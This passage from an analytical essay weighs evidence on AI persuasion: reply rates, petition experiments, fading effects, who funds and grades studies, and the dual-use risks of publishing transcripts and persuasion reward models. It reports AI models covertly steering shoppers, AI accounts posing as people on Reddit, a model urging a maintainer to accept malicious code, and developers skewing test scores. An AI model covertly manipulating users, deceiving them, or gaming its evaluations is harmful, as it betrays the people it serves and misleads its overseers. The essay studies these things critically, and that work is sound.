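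The table applies these rates to a campaign that targets 100,000 voters. It assumes a full conversation changes the minds of 20 percent of people who have one, which is near the top of what experiments have found. The last row shows a weakly persuasive leaflet for comparison.

| Scenario | People who take in the message | Minds changed |
|---|---|---|
| Paid survey in which everyone takes part | 100,000 | 20,000 |
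| 1.7% reply, and every reply becomes a full conversation | 1,700 | 340 |
| 1.7% reply, and 10–20% of those stay | 170–340 | 34–68 |
| 5–10% reply, and 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts | 500–2,000 | 100–400 |
| 60% read a leaflet that changes 1% of its readers | 60,000 | 600 |

The leaflet is twenty times less persuasive than the chatbot but changes more minds than any of the texting campaigns. The December 2025 article *For digital mass persuasion, exposure matters more than persuasiveness* makes this point in its title. The number of minds changed is the number of people reached multiplied by the share of them who are persuaded, so doubling either has the same effect. But there is far more room to improve reach. A campaign with a 1.7 percent reply rate and a 20 percent success rate could in principle raise the first almost sixtyfold but the second at most fivefold.

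The 20 percent may also be too generous. People who answer a political text may have firmer opinions than paid survey respondents, and some voters may resent the approach. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports penalties both for using AI and for trying to persuade, based on an experiment in which 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom read descriptions of campaign outreach. Because the participants were reacting to imagined messages, the results show only that a campaign could lose goodwill this way.

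AI could still make persuasion cheaper. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that chatbot persuasion costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with about $100 for ordinary campaigning. But ordinary campaigning was much easier to expand, because a campaign can buy more advertising but may run out of voters willing to talk to a chatbot.

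### Phone calls and shopping

Telephone calls show how much persuasion depends on a willing audience. *The Sound of Persuasion* (PNAS, 2026) tested whether a male voice persuades better than a female one in calls between AI agents and 4,300 Americans. A Russian newspaper report, Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), gives more details. The calls lasted two or three minutes and covered either defence spending or aid to the poor. GPT-4o asked for the person's opinion and then argued for the opposite one, in one of 14 synthetic voices. On average, opinions moved towards the AI's side, and further on defence than on aid. The voice's gender made no significant difference.

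The participants had agreed to take part and knew beforehand that they would be dealing with an AI. Voters who get an unsolicited AI call behave differently. The Star's *The year of the AI election that wasn't* (2024) describes calls that Matt Diemer, an American candidate, made in March 2024 using an AI voice that introduced itself as "Ashley, an artificial intelligence volunteer". According to the company that supplied the voice, fewer than one in ten people answer automated calls of any kind, and most of those who answered Diemer's hung up within seconds. A more natural voice might have kept some of them on the line, but it would have had no effect on people who didn't answer.

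Covert persuasion seems to work much better on shoppers. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports two experiments resembling online shopping, with 2,012 participants. Some participants shopped with AI models that covertly steered them towards sponsored products. The models were highly effective, and participants mostly failed to notice the steering. Labels disclosing the promotion did not make it much easier to recognise the persuasion.

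Customers come to a shopping assistant to ask about products, so it does not have to find an audience or wait for the subject to come up. People also usually care less about which brand they buy than about their politics. The small effect on opinions about an economic policy in Kalla's study is therefore poor evidence that covert persuasion would fail in a shop.

### From opinions to actions

The Army's films taught soldiers facts without making them keener to fight, but a recent AI study did not find a simple decline in effects from knowledge to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether models could get people to sign real petitions. Its two preregistered experiments collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults. Participants talked for about seven minutes with a model that either supported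 one of eight petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, or discussed something neutral.

To be counted as signing a petition, people had to open a separate website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation. The models raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, where support for the petitions rose by only 0.15 SD. Behaviour changed a good deal but attitudes only a little, the reverse of the soldiers' pattern.

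The request was much easier to grant than the Army's, and it came straight after the conversation. The effect was weaker for a more tedious task. When participants could earn money for the organisation by clicking on the screen up to 100 times, the models added an average of 2.3 clicks, and that increase was no longer statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded.

The researchers also found that the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of models and instructions, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the other experiment. These samples are too small to rule out a true correlation of about 0.5 in the first case or above 0.7 in the second. The figures also compare versions of the AI, not individuals, so people who changed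 their minds may still have been more likely to sign.

The results for factual arguments are better evidence that attitudes and actions respond to different things. Telling the model to give information about the issue was again among the best strategies for changing attitudes, but it was the worst of the eight at producing signatures, raising signing by 16.2 percentage points. Getting people to plan how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and letting the model mix all the techniques raised it by 23.7. Attitudes moved further where participants said they had learned more (a correlation of 0.87 in the first experiment), but signing was no higher there (−0.15).

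One possible reason is that attitudes and behaviour changed in different people. In an exploratory analysis, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found that attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. In the flood-barrier town, a chatbot might win over few opponents of the tax but get many supporters to vote. The election experiments, which measured preferences, showed a similar difference. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* reports that the models were better at winning over the other candidate's supporters than at mobilising supporters of the candidate they argued for.

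An experiment that measures only opinions can understate or overstate AI's practical effect, and it may rank models in the wrong order for a campaign that wants action. It is unknown how well signing a petition predicts more demanding behaviour. Ordinary campaign texts raise voter turnout only slightly, according to Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds*.

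### Rival messages and fading effects

Long before he tested chatbots, Joshua Kalla studied ordinary campaigning with David Broockman. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), they combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. Their best estimate of the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero.

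They found persuasion in two unusual situations. When campaigns contacted voters long before election day, researchers who measured preferences immediately found a change, but it faded. Campaigns also had some success when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign worked unusually hard to identify persuadable voters.

Competition can reduce an effect in two ways. First, a resident who has already heard the case for the flood-barrier tax from a neighbour and the local paper has little to learn from a leaflet. Second, the leaflet may raise support by 4 points while an equally good leaflet from the opponents lowers it by 4, leaving the vote unchanged. A randomised trial of one leaflet would still detect the 4 points in the second case, but it would find almost nothing if readers had heard the arguments before or had firmly made up their minds. The field experiments that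 Kalla and Broockman combined were randomised trials, so campaigns cancelling each other out can't explain the zero effect they found.

AI experiments on obscure policies avoid most of this competition because participants have rarely heard the arguments. The election experiments are more realistic because they took place during real campaigns, and they still found effects. But participants heard from one persuader at a time. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* notes that outside a study, people often choose which messages they see and also encounter contrasting ones.

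AI's persuasive effects also fade. At the rate measured for GPT-4o, if a campaign changed 340 minds in early October, only about 130 might still be changed in early November. The campaign could wait until the last week before the election, but by then voters have heard more from everyone else.

### Is AI changing minds outside experiments?

Tadepalli accepts that AI succeeds at persuasion in experiments but argues that it has had no visible effect elsewhere. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the 2026 midterms and admitted that the advertisements were not very effective. Republicans spent about 90 percent of that money and lost heavily. If the advertisements had changed minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

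This shows that AI advertising did not outweigh everything else. It can't show that the effect was zero, because there was no control group, as with the Gulf War surrender counts. Republicans might have lost by slightly more without the advertisements, and a four-point polling error would easily hide an effect of half a point in either direction. The experiments that alarmed people also tested conversations rather than advertisements, and only a few campaigns tried conversations.

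Tadepalli's other main evidence is OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations it described scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was answering. The report dates from 2024, so it covers much weaker models than today's, and it leaves out any operation that OpenAI failed to catch. Still, it fits the evidence from the Pentagon's fake accounts, which also produced plenty of text but had hardly any readers.

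Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI at Oxford, treats the experimental effects as real in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), but he calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He thinks it is harder to get someone's attention in the first place, and he expects such bottlenecks to limit AI's influence for the foreseeable future, for good purposes as well as bad.

The strength of this argument depends on who starts the conversation. Campaigns have to interrupt people and struggle to get their attention, but a voter who asks a chatbot about the economy is already paying attention. Many people now take their own questions to chatbots, and political parties have noticed. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports on a study that found chatbots presented the Republicans' economic message more coherently than the Democrats'. The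 study didn't test whether users believed the chatbots' answers.

Kalla's experiment is the best available test of that situation, and it found very little persuasion. But it covered only one economic policy and one kind of covert argument, which always opposed the user's existing view. A slanted chatbot might be more persuasive with people who have no view yet and want help deciding, for instance by leaving out a candidate's weaknesses when asked for a summary. Nobody has published a comparable field trial with such users.

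Covert field trials are also hard to run ethically. In an experiment on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, AI accounts posed as people, and some claimed professional expertise or personal trauma. The forum's moderators disclosed the experiment in April 2025, after it had ended. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), which analyses the accounts' comments, describes objections to the invented identities and to the profiling of users without their consent. Comments from such accounts can show which tactics the AI used, but not how much readers' opinions changed compared with a control group.

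Small effects can also decide close votes. If the flood-barrier tax passes by 1,010 votes to 990, it would be defeated if eleven people, about half a percent of those voting, changed sides. The one-point shift in Kalla's covert group would be enough, if it were real and every voter used such a chatbot. Bad weather or a badly printed ballot paper could also change a result this close, so the fact that a small effect could matter isn't evidence that AI has had one.

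Low reply rates are much less reassuring when the persuader needs only a few people. If 1,700 of 100,000 people reply, a campaign texting voters has mostly failed, but a fraudster has 1,700 possible victims. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists reports of state-linked groups using AI to build false identities and get hired by Western companies, and of extremist groups using it to expand recruitment. In one of the institute's own tests, a model tried to persuade the maintainer of a software project to accept malicious code, which required convincing only one person. The institute cautions that these examples don't show how effective such influence is, but election results and average opinion shifts wouldn't reveal whether it was working either.

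## Who pays, who grades and who else can use the results

A reported effect also depends on who paid for the work, who measured the effect and who decided what to publish. The table compares these roles in the six historical cases and the two current ones.

| Case | Who paid | Who measured | Did the measurers gain from a large effect? | What they published | Who used the work next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
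| Army films, 1942–45 | US Army | An Army research section that had not made the films | No | A 1949 book that reported the failures; most other studies stayed in Washington | Hovland's Yale laboratory, then advertisers |
| Project Revere, 1951–53 | US Air Force | University of Washington | Slightly, through further contracts | 54 journal papers, at least one of which left out the sponsor | Researchers studying how news spreads |
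| MKULTRA, 1953–64 | CIA | CIA agents and hired researchers | Yes, because success would justify the programme | Very little before 1977 | No known user |
| Simulmatics, 1959–70 | Political, commercial and military clients | The firm | Yes | Articles, a book and publicity by a shareholder | No proven successor |
| SCL Group, 1993–2018 | Defence ministries, the US State Department, campaigns | Mostly SCL | Yes | Descriptions of the method, but no trials | Cambridge Analytica, then a company of former staff |
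| WebOps, 2010s | US Central Command | The contractor, Colsa | Yes | No results | Not known |
| Developers' own tests | The developer | The developer | Depends on the audience | Some full papers, some short summaries | The developer, when deciding on safeguards |
| UK AI Security Institute experiments, 2025–26 | The UK government and a research charity | Institute staff and academics | In attention, but not in sales | Papers, code, data and prompts, but few conversations | Other researchers, and anyone who copies the methods |

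The firms that evaluated their own products made large claims on poor evidence, while the Army's section, which had nothing to sell, reported a failure. Eight cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest looking for bias when evaluators have a product to sell.

### What each party gains

A contractor wants its customer to see a large effect, because the customer is then more likely to renew the contract. WebOps's scoring team described direct pressure of this kind. But even when every contractor is honest, an official who receives twenty accurate reports and acts only on the five he likes will get a distorted picture. Joy Rohde, a historian of military social science, cites a study of RAND's Vietnam research in an essay for the Stimson Center. The study found that RAND's most influential work "reinforced what policymakers were already inclined to do".

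Some researchers, including Lazarsfeld and Dodd's team, gave their sponsors disappointing results. Like Hovland, they could build university careers on careful work whether or not a campaign succeeded.

A developer may want a small effect or a large one, depending on who will see the result. A low score before release can help it avoid extra safeguards, while a company that sells advertising in its chatbot would want to show advertisers a high score. One experiment may serve both purposes. Suppose a chatbot raises the yes vote on the flood-barrier tax from 45 to 49 percent. The company can truthfully tell a regulator that the vote moved by only 4 points, and tell the campaign that its chatbot delivers 9 percent more yes votes.

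No developer has been proven to have skewed a persuasion result in either direction. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both published results that looked bad for safety, but those results don't seem to have threatened a release. Bias could enter more easily through the choice of test. Automated methods rank models so differently that a developer choosing its own could find one that suits it without altering any data. It could lower its score further by counting refusals as failures.

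Safety researchers and government institutes have no product to sell, but alarming findings bring attention, which can help them win funding. The UK AI Security Institute paid for the contest between AI and expert humans described by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), and five of the paper's eight authors worked there. The abstract reports that AI beat world-class debaters and raised over three times as much money as professional canvassers, but only the full text mentions that most of AI's effect on opinion had faded months later.

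The same abstract does report that coached debaters tied with an AI limited to human speed and message length. Other researchers, including Argyle et al. and Kalla, have published results that make AI look less powerful. Chen, Kalla et al. reported no significant difference between AI and human persuasion in 2025 and a clear AI advantage in 2026. So the incentive to alarm people seems to affect what researchers emphasise more than what they find.

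Funding may also affect what researchers study. Several recent papers acknowledge civilian funders. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, supported one of the lead researchers on the 2025 UK experiments. A German state ministry supported *I understand your perspective* (2026), which examines why language models persuade people. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity concerned with threats to humanity's survival, funded *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025), which looks for signs of persuasion in a model's internal activity. Funders worried about danger will naturally ask how far a model can move someone's opinion.

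Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, argue that this question is too narrow. Most experiments treat the model as a fixed stimulus and measure short-term attitude change, leaving out what people think the chatbot is and whose interests they think it serves. Simpson similarly complained that military-funded research treated communication as transmission. But Wardle and colleagues blame the habits of social psychology, so research can be similarly narrow without military funding.

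### One study or the whole field

Rohde shows how money can shape a discipline without anyone giving orders. Until 1954, federal law all but barred the National Science Foundation from funding most social research, while the Office of Naval Research spent over $17 million on psychology alone in its first decade. Scholars learned to present their own interests as military problems. In 1952 the psychologist John Darley, whose laboratory took Navy money, compared his profession to Ado Annie, the girl in *Oklahoma!* who can't say no. In international relations, research on keeping the peace lost ground to research on using the threat of force.

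In 1964, the US Army began funding Project Camelot, a multi-million-dollar study of the causes of revolution in Latin America. Its researchers believed they were helping to prevent violence. But when people abroad learned of it in June 1965, two months after American troops had landed in the Dominican Republic, they saw an army preparing to interfere in their politics. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara cancelled the project. Rohde concludes that a study can look harmless by itself and still serve a harmful policy, so scholars have to judge the whole system as well as each project.

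Ethics review of AI persuasion mostly deals with single projects. An Oxford University committee and the UK institute's Research Assurance Board approved the contest with human experts. Reviewers can check that people have consented to a chat about tax policy and won't be harmed by it. But a committee that sees one application at a time can't easily judge whether propagandists could use the combined results of fifty such studies as a guide.

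In 2008 the Pentagon set up the Minerva Research Initiative, its most open attempt at funding social science, to pay for unclassified university research. Its administrators promised openness and academic freedom. Rohde thinks these promises protected individual studies but left the larger problem unsolved, because the programme still chose its subjects for their value to American security. WGBH's *As the War on Terror Winds Down, the Pentagon Cuts Social Science* (2020) reports that other critics thought the programme "never quite delivered". Redden (2020) reported that the Trump administration wanted to cut off the programme's main funding, about $11.4 million that year, and end 23 projects early. Supporters replied that Minerva also built connections between social scientists and the military.

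Minerva survived that attempt but not the next, in 2025. The *Department of Defense Minerva Research Initiative's University Research Announcement* set 28 February 2025 as the deadline for full applications, and the first news of cuts came two days later. In *Pentagon Makes Cuts To Prioritise Technologies For Future Battlefield* (2025), the department said it was scrapping its social science portfolio to save money and concentrate on "mission-critical activities". The cancelled work included a project on "parasocial influence", the pull of media figures whom people feel they know, according to a list from Free Government Information. Evans (2025), who defended the programme in Breaking Defense, lost three Pentagon projects, including one on AI policy. Minerva's website, with its reports on finished work, also went offline, according to Outside the Beltway's *Pentagon Shutters Research Programs*.

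Closing Minerva took military money out of part of academic social science, as some critics had wanted, but it did not create the well-funded civilian research on international affairs that Rohde had called for. Outsiders could read the research Minerva funded, but they could not check the influence campaigns that the Pentagon went on buying. General Dynamics IT's 2024 contract alone was worth 43 times Minerva's main funding for 2020, though it may cover several years.

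### What openness gives away

Persuasion research is *dual use* because the same finding can help people resist manipulation or manipulate others. Publishing everything lets others find mistakes but also copy the methods, and secrecy makes both harder.

Wardle and colleagues show what outsiders can learn from full conversations. They draw on their own analysis of the published transcripts of DebunkBot, the chatbot that Costello, Pennycook and Rand used in 2024 to argue people out of conspiracy theories. The chatbot had worked on average, so the analysis focused on people who resisted it. It found reactions that the opinion scores could not have shown. Some people dismissed the chatbot as gullible or naive, and one complained that it saw everything "as sunshine and rainbows". Wardle and colleagues also warn that such transcripts contain personal disclosures.

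The value of each kind of material to critics and manipulators varies:

| Material | How a critic can use it | How a manipulator can use it | What researchers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | Check whether it had permission to lie | Copy the best ones | Both UK studies published them |
| Code and opinion data | Recalculate the effects | Hardly at all | Both UK studies released them |
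| Conversations labelled with the change in opinion | Find errors and see why people resist | Train a model to persuade | The DebunkBot team released its transcripts; the 2026 UK study released 24 examples |
| A model that predicts which replies will persuade | Test it on other people | Use it immediately | The 2025 UK study described how to build one |

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues withheld the other conversations under a UK AI Security Institute policy. The conversations often contain personal data, and someone could use the labelled ones to train a persuasive model.

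That concern is realistic, because members of the same team had already done it. For the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a *reward model* to predict which replies would change minds. They trained it through a service OpenAI offers to outside developers, so someone copying the method would not need a data centre.

If the transcripts were withheld, others would have to collect the conversations themselves. Participants in the 2026 study earned about £12 an hour, so 56,283 conversations of 15 minutes each would cost about £170,000 in pay. That expense would deter a lone fraudster but not a government or a large company.

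Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues warn that people with little computing power could use the method and avoid the safeguards on commercial models, because it worked well on a small open model. They also expect it could work better than it did in their study, where the reward model chose only among replies written under the same instructions. But it helped commercial models much less, so a manipulator with access to a strong model would gain little from it. There is even less reason to hide the best instructions, which mainly told the model to use facts and evidence.

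Other papers deal with dual use in a short statement near the end. *I understand your perspective* warns that developers could use its findings to target particular groups and advises them not to, but this advice won't stop those who want to. *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection* (2025) calls its model for predicting persuasion a dual-use dilemma, and such a model could indeed serve as a reward model. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) studies how a persuader can choose which information to reveal. It uses harmless simulated scenarios and presents the work as a way to detect manipulation, but the same method might work in a harmful scenario. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* calls its own risks minimal, though it found links between personality and persuasion strategy that could help someone target people. That judgement seems fair, since personalisation has added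 little in larger experiments.

Some people who work on AI safety object to measuring persuasion at all. To find out how persuasive a model can be, researchers have to make it as persuasive as they can, and others can then use their score as a target. This happens easily with a reward model that scores persuasiveness, because its scores are used directly to choose what a model writes.

Defenders of testing reply that models become more persuasive whether or not anyone tests them. GPT-4o became more persuasive between two versions, and outsiders know this only because someone tested both. Regulators can't set a sensible limit on an ability that nobody has measured, and without measurements the public has to rely on what companies like SCL say about their own power.

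The defenders have the better case for tests of released models, because manipulators can try those models themselves. The objection is stronger against training a model specifically to persuade, because that creates something manipulators didn't already have. Researchers could publish the size of the effect and share the details of that work only with developers and governments. Tools for detecting persuasion fall in between. Such a tool could put a warning on a manipulative email, but a fraudster with the same tool could keep rewriting the email until the warning disappeared.

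### What each remedy would have caught

Independent evaluators would have helped most with WebOps and SCL. The State Department asked SCL to design the framework for judging its own success, and an outside evaluator could have insisted on a control group. But evaluators also need the power to act on their findings. Data specialists who visited WebOps in 2014 found that its scores were unreliable, but Colsa kept scoring its own work. With AI, independent evaluators also need access to versions of a model that don't refuse requests, access that academics usually lack.

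Preregistration would have exposed the weakness of the sleeper effect, because Hovland's team would have had to say in advance which of the 15 opinion questions should show a delayed rise. It would also have made Simulmatics define a riot before predicting one in Rochester. It would not have stopped Vicary from inventing popcorn sales, because he could have registered a plan for his cinema study and still made up the results.

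If Britain's defence ministry had published every prediction from Project Duco, including the wrong ones, SCL's customers could have seen whether "validated" meant "accurate". Publishing null results also corrects the average effect reported across a field, as the difference between nudge effects in journals and in government trials shows. But somebody has to keep the results available. Minerva's reports disappeared from its website when the programme ended.

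The Air Force paid for Project Revere's leaflet drops over American towns but never for the planned trials abroad, so it did not learn whether the rules held for a hostile audience. It also matters to follow people up over time. Until September 2026, the only result available from the contest with human experts was the immediate effect, which was nearly seven times as large as the effect that remained months later.

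Under *staged disclosure*, researchers show a problem to the people who can fix it before they tell everyone else. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) measured how often models agreed to argue for harmful views. The researchers shared an early version with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then made far fewer attempts to persuade on clearly harmful topics. Google may have planned that change anyway. The improvement did not carry over to Gemini 3 Pro, which hardly ever refused in a later test. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the process for each new model.

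Staged disclosure also needs a deadline. Hilden's CIA article, which found no secret science behind Communist interrogations, stayed classified until 1994. If the agency had released it after two years, Americans would have learned by about 1960 that the CIA's own specialists doubted the popular story of brainwashing.

None of these remedies changes who chooses the questions. Rohde recommends addressing that through civilian funding and continuing public debate among researchers, sponsors and the people affected, like the debate biologists have had over editing human genes. General Westmoreland turned down Pool's study of how bombing affected Vietnamese villagers. A civilian sponsor could have offered to fund it, but researchers would still have needed the army's cooperation to work in a war zone. Outside researchers likewise need AI companies' cooperation to test unreleased models.

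### Limits of the comparison

The historical cases are not a fair sample of persuasion programmes. MKULTRA, Simulmatics and Cambridge Analytica are famous largely because of scandal or failure. A campaign that worked may still be secret, and people rarely write books about competent studies with modest results. The cases are therefore better evidence of how people come to exaggerate an effect than of how often persuasion fails.

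Films and leaflets also could not hold a conversation. In 1945, the soldiers who noticed that the Army's radio talk left out the Soviet Union could not question the speaker, whereas a chatbot could have answered them at once. In the experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, conversation was clearly more persuasive than a written message. Canvassers and interrogators could always converse, but each could talk to only a few people a day. The weak results of older mass media are therefore a poor guide to how well an AI can persuade someone who is already talking to it, though they remain relevant to getting that person's attention.

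AI models also improve while researchers are studying them, whereas *The Battle of Britain* was the same film in 1945 as in 1943. Within about a year, the evidence shifted from AI matching humans at persuasion to AI clearly outperforming them. A null result for one model may not hold for the next.

The printer had no influence over what the Air Force's leaflets said, but an AI developer can decide which positions its models will argue for, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out. The developer could therefore tilt a campaign even if both sides had bought access to the same model.
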